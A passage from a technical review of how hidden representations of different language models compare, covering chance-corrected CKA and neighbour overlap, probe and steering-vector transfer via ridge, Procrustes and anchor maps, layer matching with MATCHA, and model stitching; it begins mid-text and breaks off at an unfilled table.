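A perfect match still scores 1 after the correction, and anything typical of chance scores 0. If the thresholds are about equal to the baselines in the example above, a raw CKA of 0.75 becomes 0.24 with 1,000 inputs and 0.70 with 10,000.

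Taking the highest score inside step 2 is essential because, when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then picked the best, the result still rose with the number of layers. The procedure takes little compute for CKA and neighbour overlap because each shuffle only relabels existing tables. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap.

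Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. Many tokens from the same document would not be, so the shuffle would need to preserve the document groups.

### What remained after the correction

Gröger and colleagues measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after the correction:

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
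| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After the correction, the global scores lost much of their upward trend with capability, while neighbour overlap kept nearly all of it. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score, so the correction only weakened the evidence that global similarity grows with capability. A version of CKA sensitive only to very short distances showed no reliable similarity. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

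Others dispute both parts of that conclusion. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the inputs, which is not very local. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) draws each item's neighbours from up to 15 million candidates. The overlap between a vision model and the language model OpenLlama 3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the same test, the overlap between two models of the same modality, such as OpenLlama 3B and 13B, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. So two language models may still share the fine detail that images and text don't.

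Shi and colleagues question whether global convergence is lost. The CKA baseline is highest for layers that vary in many directions, which need not be the layers that match best. The threshold for a search over layers tends to follow the highest baseline, so in a model line where that baseline grows quickly, the correction can subtract more and more from a match found at other layers. For the first Llama models, the correction changed a correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues predicted the drop from each model's own features, without using the similarity between models. When they compared fixed middle or final layers, the trend kept its sign after correction. They consider global convergence an open question.

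The drop in correlation for debiased CKA, from 0.65 to −0.01, is harder to explain because there should have been little left to subtract. Debiased CKA already has a baseline of zero, and its shuffled scores at 1,024 inputs should have a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 for any one pair of layers, according to the formula of Shi and colleagues.

CKA and neighbour overlap also differ in whether they compare actual distances or only relations, such as which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes this distinction and looks for relations that hold across the whole dataset. It uses minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks that connect all the inputs, and finds that these converge too. But a minimum spanning tree always joins each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88% of the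 tree edges that vision and language models share, so the new measure mostly repeats the local result.

### Six small language models

All of these corrected trends come from comparisons of language models with vision models. A researcher four weeks into interpretability, working alone on one graphics card, ran a smaller but more relevant set of tests on pairs of language models. The six models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B. The researcher took hidden states at nine evenly spaced depths for 10,000 prompts and compared them using debiased CKA. Debiasing matters because the raw baseline for the widest pair, Llama 3.2 3B and Pythia 2.8B, could be as high as 0.22.

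| Pair | Highest debiased CKA | Average over depths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The scores across families are low but above chance. None of 500 shuffles reached the observed value for any of these pairs, whether the test used the highest score or the average.

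Similarity between the two Llama models peaked at 0.91 at the first depth, before either had done much computation. The paper attributed this to their shared tokenizer, but both models also descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so they may have inherited similar token vectors. Early similarity alone does not explain why their last layers still scored 0.89.

Across families, CKA peaked in the late layers and then fell sharply in the last few. Earlier work on linear relations between models instead found the best agreement at the end. Both results can be true, because a stretch that a fitted matrix would undo lowers CKA, and because these families use different tokenizers and so predict different tokens.

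The project then tested whether the scores predict anything useful. It fitted linear maps on general text and used them to transfer linear probes between Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and between Gemma and Qwen. For the Llama pair, a transferred probe that separates sports news from other news reached 97% accuracy, against 98.6% for a native probe. The transferred sentiment probe did worse. The write-up gives its accuracy as about 75% in one place and 66.7% in another, against 86.2% for the native probe, so it kept between 46% and 69% of the native performance above chance. A probe for toxic text reached 73.9%.

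Between Gemma and Qwen, the probes reached 71.3% accuracy on sports news and 63.6% on toxic text, but stayed at chance on sentiment. Oddly, a map fitted on the sports-news task itself reached only 50.2%, worse than the map fitted on general text. A full matrix between these two models has 3.5 million entries, far too many to estimate reliably from the data without strong regularisation, so some of the weakness may come from the fitting rather than the models.

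Predicting the next token is a harder test than predicting a yes-or-no label because it requires much more of the hidden state. For the two Llama models, the transferred probe was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the native one. Restricting the map to 256 dimensions lowered accuracy to 51.2%, and restricting it to four lowered it to 19.1%.

Gemma and Qwen have different vocabularies, so the project used the 500 most frequent tokens whose text matches exactly in both. On these tokens, the transferred probe got 4.9% right, against 75.3% for the native one. But the project estimated that even a perfect transfer could reach only 10.3%, because the two models seldom give the same answer in the same context. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the design of the test. When the probe only had to predict the next token's part of speech, accuracy across families rose to 25–30%,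 against 37.8% for the native probe. The newcomer warned that a probe could reach some of this accuracy just by learning that nouns and verbs are common. The probe transferred between the two Llama models did as well as a native probe on this task.

CKA and the transfer tests thus rank the two relationships in the same order. This is some evidence that CKA tracks something useful, but the transfer tests covered only one related pair and one unrelated pair, so almost any sensible measure would have produced the same ranking. The two Llama models also share an ancestor, so their similarity is poor evidence about the effect of family membership alone. The two Pythia models would have been a better test because they share training data but no weights. The study included both but did not compare them with each other.

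### Why the gap depends on the measure

Another comparison of language models found almost no difference in similarity between related and unrelated pairs. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) studied GPT-2 XL, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 324 short texts about 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens or the greatest common divisor, with three texts for each concept in each of six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. In each model they averaged the hidden states for each concept, then kept the ten directions in which the 18 averages varied most.

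They compared these ten-dimensional spaces using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which averages the correlations between the best-matched linear combinations of two models' states. They also compared the distances between the concept averages. The table sets their results beside those of the six-model project:

| Measure | Related pair | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest debiased CKA, whole hidden state | 0.91 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
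| Average debiased CKA, whole hidden state | 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| CCA, ten concept directions | 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Agreement of distances between concept averages | 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.89 |

The related pair in the last two rows is Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Mistral and Llama, which come from different companies, score 0.90 on CCA, nearly the same as the Qwen pair. The four lowest scores all involve GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest of the five models. In this small sample, being an old, weak model lowers the score more than belonging to a different family does.

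Part of the contrast with the CKA results comes from the choice of directions. The form of a text influenced the full hidden states far more than its concept did. Distances between states correlated at 0.43 to 0.53 with differences in form, but at only 0.10 to 0.20 with differences in concept. CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so it mainly reflects whatever dominates the hidden state. Yuan and Su used the concept labels to discard most of this dominant variation and keep ten directions where agreement was more likely. Two models could differ widely in how they represent the form of a text and still arrange the concepts similarly.

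CCA is also less strict than CKA, because invertible linear changes within either space don't affect its score. For example, the score stays the same if one model stretches a direction tenfold. If unrelated models differ mainly by such changes, they will score as similar under CCA even when they don't under CKA.

The CCA scores also lack a null baseline, so a score of 0.79 is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. For 324 unrelated inputs and ten dimensions per model, chance would give about 0.15. But these inputs come in 18 concept groups, and Yuan and Su chose the directions that separate the groups. After centring, the 18 group averages span only 17 dimensions, and two ten-dimensional spaces inside 17 dimensions must overlap in at least three. If only the averages mattered, two unrelated models would score about 0.7. The texts within each group also vary, so the true baseline lies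 somewhere between 0.15 and 0.7. Finding it would require shuffling whole concepts instead of single texts.

Qwen2.5 3B and 7B may also be less closely related than the two Llama models, since there is no documentation that they share weights. A more distant relationship would narrow the gap under any measure.

However, strong agreement across families doesn't depend on choosing ten directions. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed descriptions of photographs and ranked the distances between descriptions of the same kind of object. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 across families. The texts were all of one type, so the comparison didn't test whether the models agree on how code differs from prose or English from Chinese.

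When moving a tool between models, the similarity that matters is in the part of the hidden state the tool uses. A probe reads a single direction, so it might transfer between models with a low overall CKA, as the sports probe partly did between Gemma and Qwen. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the whole state, so agreement in ten concept directions out of several thousand would do little to help it transfer.

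## Fitting a map between two hidden spaces

Fitting a map from source states to target states is ordinary regression. The usual procedure is:

1. Run both models on the same texts and save their hidden states.
2. Pair each source vector with the target vector for the same stretch of text.
3. Decide which source layer should predict which target layer.
4. Fit the map on most of the pairs.
5. Measure how well it predicts the target's states on texts left out of the fit.

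### Pairing tokens

If both models use the same tokenizer, token 12 in one corresponds to token 12 in the other. With different tokenizers, the positions no longer match. In an example from Jiralerspong and Bricken, one model treats "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Their procedure compares the decoded text of both sequences from left to right. Where the tokens differ, it extends a window in each sequence until both windows contain the same text, then keeps only the hidden state of the last token in each. The state at "1989" is therefore paired with the state at "9". Both models have processed the whole number by that point, and attention lets the last token draw on everything before it.

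*CSD* (2026), a method for distilling between models with different tokenizers, finds the same windows from character positions. It starts with one token from each side and keeps adding the next token to whichever side ends earlier in the text, until both sides end at the same character.

Gorbett and Jana use a simpler rule, pairing each target token with the first source token that ends at the same character or later. Every target token gets a partner, but some source tokens extend past the target token. If the target tokenizer splits "1989" into "198" and "9" and the source tokenizer does not, "198" is paired with "1989", whose state already reflects the 9 that the target model has yet to predict. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) avoids this by keeping only the boundaries that both tokenizers share, which discards some tokens.

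*SharedSAE* (2026) runs the window method on four or five models at once, so a window closes only where all of them have a boundary. Its failures include five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word with vowel points and a Lao royal name. Some tokenizers split a character in these scripts into several tokens. An unfinished character decodes to a placeholder that matches nothing in the other models, so the window grows past its permitted length.

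Many studies avoid the problem by taking one vector per text. Sudakov and colleagues use the last token of each prompt. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens. Neither method fits the map on individual tokens from the middle of a text, so the map may work poorly for a sparse autoencoder, which normally runs on every token.

### Choosing layers

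Models with different numbers of layers need a rule for matching them. The most common is relative depth, which pairs layer $\ell_t$ of a target with $L_t$ layers to layer

$$\ell_s = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_t}\, \ell_t \right\rfloor$$

of a source with $L_s$ layers. Layer 8 of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B is then paired with layer 14 of the 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Counting back from the output instead would pair it with layer 20, but this only works if the source has at least as many layers as the target. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose one depth in advance, about 44% of the way through each model. Trying every pair of layers and keeping the best is also possible, provided the choice is made on different texts from the final test.

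### Ridge regression

Subtract each model's average state, then stack the paired source states as the rows of a matrix $S$ and the target states as the rows of $T$. Ridge regression finds the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert M s_i - t_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_F^2$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are paired rows. The solution is

$$M = T^\top S\,(S^\top S + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

and the full map is $h_t \approx M h_s + b$, with an offset $b$ that sends the source's average state to the target's.

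The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when $M$ has millions of entries. Ridge multiplies the unpenalised estimate along each principal direction of the source states (an eigenvector of $S^\top S$) by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2$ is the states' total squared spread along that direction. This leaves the estimate almost unchanged where the spread is large and shrinks it nearly to zero where the spread is small and the estimate would otherwise be mostly noise.

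A suitable $\lambda$ for one model can be useless for another. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance per coordinate among texts of the same class, and found about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) therefore ties the penalty to the data:

$$\lambda = 0.01 \cdot \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S^\top S)}{d}$$

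where $d$ is the number of source dimensions, so that $\lambda$ is 1% of the average squared spread. Sadeghi and Becker tried several values and kept the one that worked best on 3,200 held-out texts.

A ridge map can rotate, stretch, shear or flatten a space, and it works between models of any widths. It cannot bend the space, so it will miss any curved relation between the models. No map, linear or not, can restore information that the source model's state lacks.

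### Rotations

A Procrustes map minimises the same squared error without the penalty, but the matrix $Q$ must be a rotation or reflection. Since $Q$ leaves the length of every $s_i$ unchanged, minimising the error is the same as maximising $\sum_i t_i \cdot Q s_i$. The singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation, gives the answer:

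$$T^\top S = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad Q = U V^\top$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge map approaches $T^\top S/\lambda$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that this limit has the same $U$ and $V$ as the Procrustes rotation but keeps the stretches in $\Sigma$, which Procrustes sets to 1. In one of the paper's comparisons, where cross-validation chose a large $\lambda$, the Procrustes rotation kept 85% of the ridge map's effect on the model that received the mapped vectors.

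A rotation cannot correct the kind of stretch that also lowers CKA. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also lists equal widths as a requirement of the method, but there are two ways around this. Gabriel and colleagues first reduce every model to the same number of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker keep only as many columns of $U$ and $V$ as the narrower model has dimensions. Their map preserves lengths when the target is wider than the source, but discards some source directions when the target is narrower.

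The best map can depend on how the maps are scored. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared maps between language models trained on different languages, for 36 language pairs. The ridge map had lower squared error than the rotation for every pair. But the rotation was more accurate for every pair at finding the matching sentence by nearest neighbour, by 11 percentage points on average. The paper attributes this to rotations preserving angles. Shrinkage probably contributes too. A ridge map pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, which reduces squared error but brings the predictions closer together, making the right neighbour harder to identify.

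### Anchor coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed a method with nothing to fit. They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, run them through each model, and describe any other state by its cosine similarity to each anchor's state:

$$r(h) = \big(\cos(h, a_1),\ \cos(h, a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(h, a_n)\big)$$

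With 300 anchors, 300 numbers represent a text in every model, and the 40th is always the text's similarity to the 40th anchor. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a model's space leaves these numbers unchanged, but shifting the whole space changes them, so the method works best on centred states.

They tested it on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 shared words and 300 random anchors. A word's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in anchor coordinates. In anchor coordinates, a word's nearest neighbour in the other set was usually the word itself.

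Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, adapted the method to language models. Their anchors are 300 benchmark prompts. Let $\mu$ be the average anchor state and $\hat{A}$ the matrix whose rows are the anchor states after subtracting $\mu$ and scaling each to length 1. Then

$$r(h) = \hat{A}\,\frac{h - \mu}{\lVert h - \mu \rVert}, \qquad r(v) = \hat{A}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

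for a state $h$ and a direction $v$. The direction needs no centring because it is already a difference between states. To move a direction into a new model, they multiply its anchor coordinates by the transpose of that model's own $\hat{A}$.

This last step is not an exact inverse, as Kim and Han note. The result is a weighted sum of anchor states, so with 300 anchors it can reach at most 299 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. The step also exaggerates the directions in which the anchors vary most, since moving a direction into anchor coordinates and back within one model multiplies it by $\hat{A}^\top \hat{A}$. Anchor coordinates share the main weakness of rotations, because uneven stretching changes cosines. Kim and Han found good agreement on behavioural directions among four model families, but not with Gemma.

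### Steering vectors and probes need different matrices

Suppose we fit a map in each direction, $h_t \approx M h_s + b$ from source to target and $h_s \approx N h_t + c$ back. Steering vectors and probes need different rules for transfer, as they did for models with identical predictions. Sadeghi and Becker derive both rules for fitted maps.

A steering vector is a displacement. Adding $v$ to the source state moves the mapped state from $M h_s + b$ to $M(h_s + v) + b$. The offset cancels, and the change is $Mv$. So the steering vector for the target is

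$$v_t = M v$$

A probe computes a score from a state. To use a source probe $w$ on the target, we replace the source state in its score with the prediction from the target state:

$$w \cdot h_s \approx w \cdot (N h_t + c) = (N^\top w) \cdot h_t + w \cdot c$$

The last term is the same for every text, so it only shifts the threshold. The probe for the target is therefore

$$w_t = N^\top w$$

For example, suppose that the target has the same hidden states as the source, except that the first axis is doubled and the second is halved:

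$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$ when mapped as a steering vector and $(0.5, 2)$ when mapped as a probe. The cosine between the two results is $2/4.25$, or 0.47. To keep the score the same, the probe needs a smaller weight on the axis that the map stretched. A source state $(x, y)$ becomes $(2x, 0.5y)$, and the correct probe still gives it a score of $x + y$. Using $(2, 0.5)$ as the probe would give $4x + 0.25y$, which puts very little weight on the second axis.

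If the map is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so $N^\top = M$ and the two rules give the same result. The more unevenly a map stretches the space, the more the choice of rule matters. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. When they moved probes into Gemma, the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of the native probe's performance above chance, while the steering rule kept between −10% and 17%. The steering rule kept 62% to 87% between the other pairs. The relation between Gemma and the other two models therefore seems to be far from a rotation.

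In practice $N$ is not the inverse of $M$. A map between models of different widths has no exact inverse, and each regression shrinks the components it predicts poorly. If a source coordinate and a target coordinate correlate at 0.7, the two fitted slopes multiply to 0.49, so a round trip returns about half of the original displacement. This affects any method that maps a state into another model, edits it there and maps the change back.

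### MATCHA: learning which layers correspond

Matching by relative depth pairs each target layer with one source layer. In October 2026 Sudakov and colleagues introduced MATCHA, which instead learns a weighted mixture of source layers for each target layer. They tested it on all 42 ordered pairs of their seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models.

Let $x_j$ be the source's hidden state after layer $j$, at the last token of the prompt. Each target layer $\ell$ has a learned vector $q_\ell$, which MATCHA compares with a projection of every source layer's state. The results become weights that add up to 1:

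$$\alpha_{\ell j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_\ell \cdot W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of $q_\ell$. The prediction for the target layer is then

$$z_\ell = W \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, x_j, \qquad \hat{t}_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{FF}(z_\ell)$$

All layers share one matrix $W$ and one small feed-forward network FF, so the map is not affine. The weights depend on the source's states, so they can change from prompt to prompt. Training minimises the squared error on prompts from LIMA, an instruction dataset with 1,030 training conversations and 300 test prompts.

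Their main score is recall. For each test prompt, they check whether the mapped state is closer to the target's state for that prompt than to its state for any other. The relative-depth version in this table uses the same $W$, FF and training, and differs only in how it pairs layers:

| Source compared with target | MATCHA | Relative depth | Counting back from the output | Weights from CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
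| Same number of layers | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| More layers | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Fewer layers | 0.81 | 0.69 | not possible | 0.57 |

(Sudakov and colleagues call the last two groups "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger", but they sorted the models by depth. Mapping from the 36-layer Qwen2.5 3B to the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B counts as bigger to smaller.)

The gains over relative depth were largest across families, since relative depth left less room for improvement within them. Averaging the reported results for individual pairs gives relative depth a recall of 0.88 among the three related Llama models, 0.77 among the three Qwen2.5 models and 0.68 across families.

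Most of the learned weight falls near the relative-depth line, spread over a band of neighbouring layers. Keeping only the highest-weighted source layer lowered every retrieval score, which Sudakov and colleagues take as evidence that the correspondence involves several layers. This test is weak, because they trained the rest of the map on a mixture of layers and then removed all but one. The comparison with the relative-depth version is better evidence, because they trained that version on single layers from the start.

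It is less clear that the weights need to depend on the prompt. Versions trained with fixed weights did worse on average. But averaging MATCHA's learned weights over validation prompts and freezing them gave the lowest squared error of any method in 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for full MATCHA. The frozen version was unreliable, though. From Qwen2.5 3B to Gemma, its recall was 0.28, against 0.78 for full MATCHA.

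Pairs with Gemma did worse overall, most clearly in next-token prediction agreement, which scored 0.30 to 0.32 for maps into Gemma and 0.42 to 0.46 on average. MATCHA beat relative depth by only about 0.01 on that score in each group, even though it raised recall by around 0.1. Finding the right prompt more often evidently did little to improve the predictions. Sudakov and colleagues also used the maps to transfer probes and steering vectors.

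### Five models in one shared space

Gabriel and colleagues (October 2026) rotated the hidden spaces of five models into one common space, so they didn't have to fit a separate map for every pair. Four of the models are transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B). The fifth, Mamba-1.4B, is a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of using attention.

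They wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, and later a second set of 200 as a check. After averaging each text's hidden states over its tokens, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the 100 directions in which each model's states varied most. Generalized Procrustes analysis then finds a rotation $R_m$ for each model's reduced states $X_m$ by minimising

$$\sum_{m=1}^{5} \lVert X_m R_m - G \rVert_F^2, \qquad G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} X_m R_m$$

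The computation alternates between rotating each model towards the average $G$ and recomputing $G$, so no model acts as the reference.

To test the space, they took the position one model gave a held-out text and looked for the nearest of 32 held-out texts as placed by another model. At the final layer, the rotations found the right text 91% of the time on one set and 93% on the other, compared with 3% by guessing. Separate linear maps for each pair of models reached 82% and 85%. In the middle layers the linear maps did better, at 56% to 67% compared with 26% to 40% for the rotations.

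The linear maps had up to 4.2 million entries and were fitted on 128 texts without a ridge penalty. A penalty might have closed the gap with rotations at the final layer, but Gabriel and colleagues did not try one, so the result there does not show that the models differ only by a rotation. The result for the middle layers is more informative, because the linear maps won even without a penalty. Rotations alone are evidently too restrictive there. In the four transformers, at least 98% of the variance in the middle layers lay in two directions, and a rotation cannot adjust how far each model stretches them.

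They also fitted the space on eight categories of ordinary prose and tested it on other kinds of text, in pools of ten, where guessing would score 10%. Commands and plain lists scored 90%, but mathematical expressions only 30%. Symbols seem to cause more trouble than numbers, since prose full of numbers scored 81% and notation dense with symbols scored 24%. These percentages are rough because each type had only ten texts.

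### What small fitting sets hide

Each fit uses 128 texts, whose hidden states span at most 127 dimensions after centring, although each state has 1,536 or 2,048. Accuracy levelled off as Gabriel and colleagues raised the shared space's dimension to 200, because every dimension beyond the 127th was empty. They at first took this plateau for a property of the models, but their data cannot show how many dimensions the five models share.

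*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) proves that a ridge map deletes whatever part of a new state lies outside the span of the states used for fitting, whereas a rotation deletes nothing. In its example with two fitting texts in three dimensions, the fitted linear map sets the third coordinate to zero, while the rotation leaves it unchanged. In its experiment on judging claims in different languages, with 750 fitting states, at most 1.7% of a new state lay outside the span. The ridge map still scored 0.786, below the 0.820 scored without a map, so the deletion cannot explain most of the loss. The paper also points to the map's rescaling of directions inside the span as another cause.

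The advantage of rotations in that proof matters less for separately trained models. In the fact-checking experiment, using no map already worked well, so source and target had nearly the same coordinates, and leaving an unseen direction unchanged was a sensible default. Between two unrelated models, the data don't determine where an unseen direction should go, so a rotation preserves its length but maps it to an arbitrary direction.

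Retrieval scores can also be high even when the fit is poor. Command-V, an earlier competitor of MATCHA, fits a separate linear regression for each target layer. From Llama 3.2 1B to 3B it had a recall of 0.90, yet its squared error was seven times MATCHA's (0.516 against 0.071). From Llama 3.2 1B to Gemma 2 2B its error was 508, against 7.8 for MATCHA. Overfitting is a likely cause, since the source has 2,048 coordinates and there were at most 1,030 prompts. Retrieval counts a mapped state as a success if it lands closer to the right text than to the alternatives, which is easier when there are fewer alternatives. The 91% that Gabriel and colleagues report from pools of 32 is therefore not comparable with MATCHA's 0.81 to 0.85 from 300 test prompts.

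A larger fitting set doesn't help if its texts differ too much from those the map will be used on. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 Wikipedia passages and measured $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a map predicts. It was 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia passages, but only 0.13 to 0.26 on the question-and-answer texts for their truthfulness probes and 0.23 to 0.47 on the restaurant and business reviews for their sentiment probes. Testing only on held-out Wikipedia passages would not have revealed this drop.

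Adding the missing kind of text to the fit can fix much of this. When Gabriel and colleagues added computer code and other languages, accuracy on new texts of those kinds rose from 45% to 84%, while accuracy on the original eight categories fell from 92% to 90%. They did not try adding mathematics, so the poor score there may reflect a real difference between the models or a lack of examples in the fit.

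## Running one model on another's hidden states

Stitching tests whether a target model can use the hidden states that a map gives it. The source processes a text $x$ up to some layer, the map $T$ converts its hidden states, and the rest of the target turns them into predictions:

$$p = B_{>m}\big(T(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big)$$

Here $A_{\le \ell}$ is the source's first $\ell$ layers, and $B_{>m}$ is everything in the target after layer $m$, including the output head. Researchers train only $T$, then compare the stitched model's loss or accuracy with the target's.

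A map's error can be a poor guide to how well the target model performs on the mapped states. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) fed hidden states from RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, into Tulu-Pythia-6.9B, a transformer. Their map predicted between 0.56 and 0.58 of the variance in Pythia's states at all four depths, yet accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 60% at the shallowest stitch to 47% at the deepest. CKA, a similarity score, would have been no better a guide. It averaged only 0.05 between layers at the same depth, although every stitch did much better than guessing. Stitching is a stricter test than CKA because the target model has to compute with the states it receives, but it is also more lenient because the map can undo any stretching between the two models' states.

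The method comes from image recognition. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a trained linear layer, and called the result a "Franken-CNN". *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) revived the idea and defined the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus the error of the network supplying the upper layers. Networks that started from different random weights and were trained on the same small images had almost no penalty at any layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik and colleagues, 2021) found that one affine layer was often enough to join networks with the same architecture.

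### Small and large models of one line

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched a smaller model to a larger one in three model lines. The two models in each pair share a tokenizer and, broadly, their training data. Let $a$ and $b$ be the small and the large model's hidden states for the same token. Chen and colleagues fitted an affine map in each direction, $T_\uparrow$ up to the large model and $T_\downarrow$ down to the small one, by minimising

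$$\lVert T_\uparrow a - b \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow b - a \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow a - a \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow b - b \rVert^2$$

The first two terms are ordinary regression. The terms with $\alpha$ penalise any change in a state mapped to the other model's space and back, which pushes each map to undo the other. After several strengths were tried, $\alpha$ was set to 1. The penalty lowered the stitched models' losses, and it also suits the transfer of sparse autoencoders, which needs a map in each direction.

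Chen and colleagues trained their mappings to match hidden states, without including the target model's predictions in the objective. Training on predictions would have required running the later layers of both models at every step, and matching the states worked well enough. They used hidden states from 180,000 samples of web text for training and another 1,000 for testing. They stitched Gemma 2 about three-quarters of the way through its layers, and Pythia and GPT-2 nearer the middle.

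The table gives the loss on next-token prediction, where lower is better. Percentages are relative to the model that makes the final prediction.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 (under 1%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
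| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.07 (under 1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.53 (under 1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Loss is a logarithm, so the percentages understate the damage. When loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls by a factor of about 2.5. In the other direction, loss rises from 2.52 to 2.73, and the factor is about 1.2.

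Part of the asymmetry comes from the baseline, since an upward stitch is compared with the better model. GPT-2 small stitched into medium has a loss of 3.08, which is 11% worse than medium's but almost the same as small's alone. The stitch lost hardly anything that the small model had, but medium's later layers could not make up for the missing early layers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result.

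That explanation does not cover the other two pairs. Gemma 2 2B stitched into 9B has a loss of 3.28, far worse than the 2.52 of 2B alone. One possible reason is that the 2B model has only 2,304 numbers per hidden state and the 9B model has 3,584, so an affine map from 2B can reach only a 2,304-dimensional slice of the larger space. But the last column of the table shows that when 9B states are mapped to the 2B space and back, which puts them in the same slice, the 9B model's loss rises by only 0.30. The real 2B states raise it by 0.92, so at least two-thirds of the increase must come from what those states contain. Either they lack something that the 9B model's last nine layers need, or they hold it in a form that no affine map can extract. Stitching downward is easier because the 9B states probably contain most of what the 2B model's layers need, and the map can discard the rest.

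Mapping the small model's states into the large model's space and back loses almost nothing, but none of the large model's layers run in between. The result shows only that the larger space can hold the smaller model's states and that the maps learned to invert each other, as the penalty trained them to do. The 9B model still can't use those states well.

### Reading one model's last state with another's head

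Chen and colleagues left pairs from different families to future work. Gorbett and Jana studied such pairs in a paper they first titled *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models*. They stitched the models together after the source's final layer, where linear identifiability gives the most reason to expect a match. An affine map converts the source's final hidden state, and the target's output head uses the result to predict the next token. They tested 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, fitting each map by ridge regression on 4,000 examples.

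On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they obtained these accuracies:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | 1 alone | 2 alone | 1 through 2's head | 2 through 1's head |
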